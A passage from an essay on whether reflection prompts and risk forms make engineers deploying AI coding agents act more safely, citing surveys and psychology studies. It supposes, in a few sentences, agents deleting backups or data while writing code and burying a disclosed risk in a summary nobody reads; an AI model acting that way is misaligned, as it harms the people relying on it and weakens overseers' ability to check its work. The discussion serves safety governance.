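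The form also creates a record. If the head of infrastructure accepts the risk and the agent deletes the backups in March, nobody can say that the problem never came up. That gives the person with authority a reason to read the form carefully. But a record can also make people write less, particularly if they think a lawyer might read it later. And it can hurt a junior engineer if the company blames whoever wrote the problem down for having known about it.

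Asking everyone the same question also makes objections more ordinary. The practitioners who helped Madaio and colleagues design a fairness checklist hoped it would have this effect. One of Widder and colleagues' respondents worked at a company where nobody had to take part in military software projects. Such a rule lets an engineer decline without accusing a colleague of anything.

The people with authority could answer reflection prompts themselves. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains questions about a safety decision at a fictional company, RobotCorp. In one, a premortem, participants imagine that the decision has turned out to be unsafe six months later and describe what they misjudged. In another, they consider what a rival would gain and lose by deploying the same system without further controls. The second question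 at least gets people to examine the competitive pressure, which they might otherwise treat as fixed.

This reply to the objection is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Ethics staff say early, mandatory reviews would help, and some Stanford researchers said such a review had changed their projects. None of these studies tested whether sending engineers' concerns to a more senior person leads to safer systems.

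### When reflection replaces action

A company can also use reflection as a substitute for change. Widder and colleagues warn that tools for spotting ethical problems can make unimaginative engineers seem like the main problem and training the solution, which draws attention away from business decisions. Deng and colleagues cite concerns that documentation may become a compliance exercise. A lab could hold a premortem before every release and publish how many it held without changing any agent's credentials.

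Something similar might happen in an individual's mind. Psychologists use the term "moral licensing" for a tendency to behave worse after a good deed, as if the deed had earned permission. An engineer who has spent an hour discussing risks might feel responsible enough to skip the tedious work of rewriting the permission file.

The evidence for moral licensing is weak for such a well-known effect. In 2015 Irene Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 studies and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, but published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in 2019, they got an effect of 0.18 with one method and about zero with another.

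A 2005 experiment on conflicts of interest is closer to the case of a release form. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people advise others on the value of a jar of coins. Some advisers earned more if the other person guessed too high. Those who had to disclose this gave more exaggerated advice than those who didn't. They may have felt that the other person had received fair warning, or expected the other person to discount their advice.

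A deployment lead who writes "the agent may delete data" might likewise feel that they have warned everyone. Nobody appears to have tested this with engineers. A lab could guard against it by tracking what happened to each concern, including unanswered ones, instead of counting completed forms.

### Who decides when an agent writes the code?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs. Engineers there make fewer decisions about individual lines of code and more when describing a task, setting an agent's permissions or reviewing its work. In an interview with the German research institute bidt, software ethics researcher Jan Gogoll argues that coding assistants make developers' ethical responsibility more important, because the assistants generate code quickly but take no responsibility for its effects.

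Suppose an engineer tells an agent to "set up automatic deployment for the billing service". The agent chooses a template, writes the configuration and runs the tests. If the engineer then fills in a form about the design's risks, they may have to explain choices that no person considered. The form would be more useful before the engineer writes the task, when adding "use credentials that can't delete anything" takes a few seconds.

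Reviewing the finished code isn't enough, because an agent can do damage while writing it, such as running a command that deletes data but leaves no trace in the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely.

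In the survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, gave agents more freedom than developers who didn't. This is some evidence against the idea that awareness leads to caution. But people who give agents more freedom may also see more go wrong, so awareness needn't have made anyone careless. The survey relied on self-reports, and its participants weren't a representative sample.

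Wu and colleagues also asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers asked for limits on what agents can do, actions people can observe, or effects people can undo. Narrow credentials and protected backups would meet much of that demand, so what engineers want here largely matches a lab's safety interests.

The agent autonomy that developers reported varied more between developers than between activities. An agent's freedom may therefore depend more on who is using it than on how risky the work is. Shared default permissions would reduce that variation without relying on each engineer to answer a question well.

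Another good time to ask a question is when the agent presents its plan, since Claude Code's users seem to check plans more closely than individual requests. An engineer could answer "What does this plan let the agent delete?" before the agent does anything.

A lab could also include the question in the standing instructions the agent receives with every task. This may work for known risks, because explicit security instructions helped in the 2026 password study, and listing harms before answering made language models' answers less harmful in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Some of the obstacles that Widder and colleagues describe, such as visas and family expenses, also don't apply to an agent.

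An agent can list a risk and carry on, much as a team can. It might mention that its credentials give it access to the backups, but only deep in a summary that nobody reads. If its instructions tell it to stop and ask, someone still has to answer, and that person may be under pressure from a director to release on time. Nobody appears to have compared asking the same safety question of the engineer before the task, the agent during it, and the reviewer afterward.
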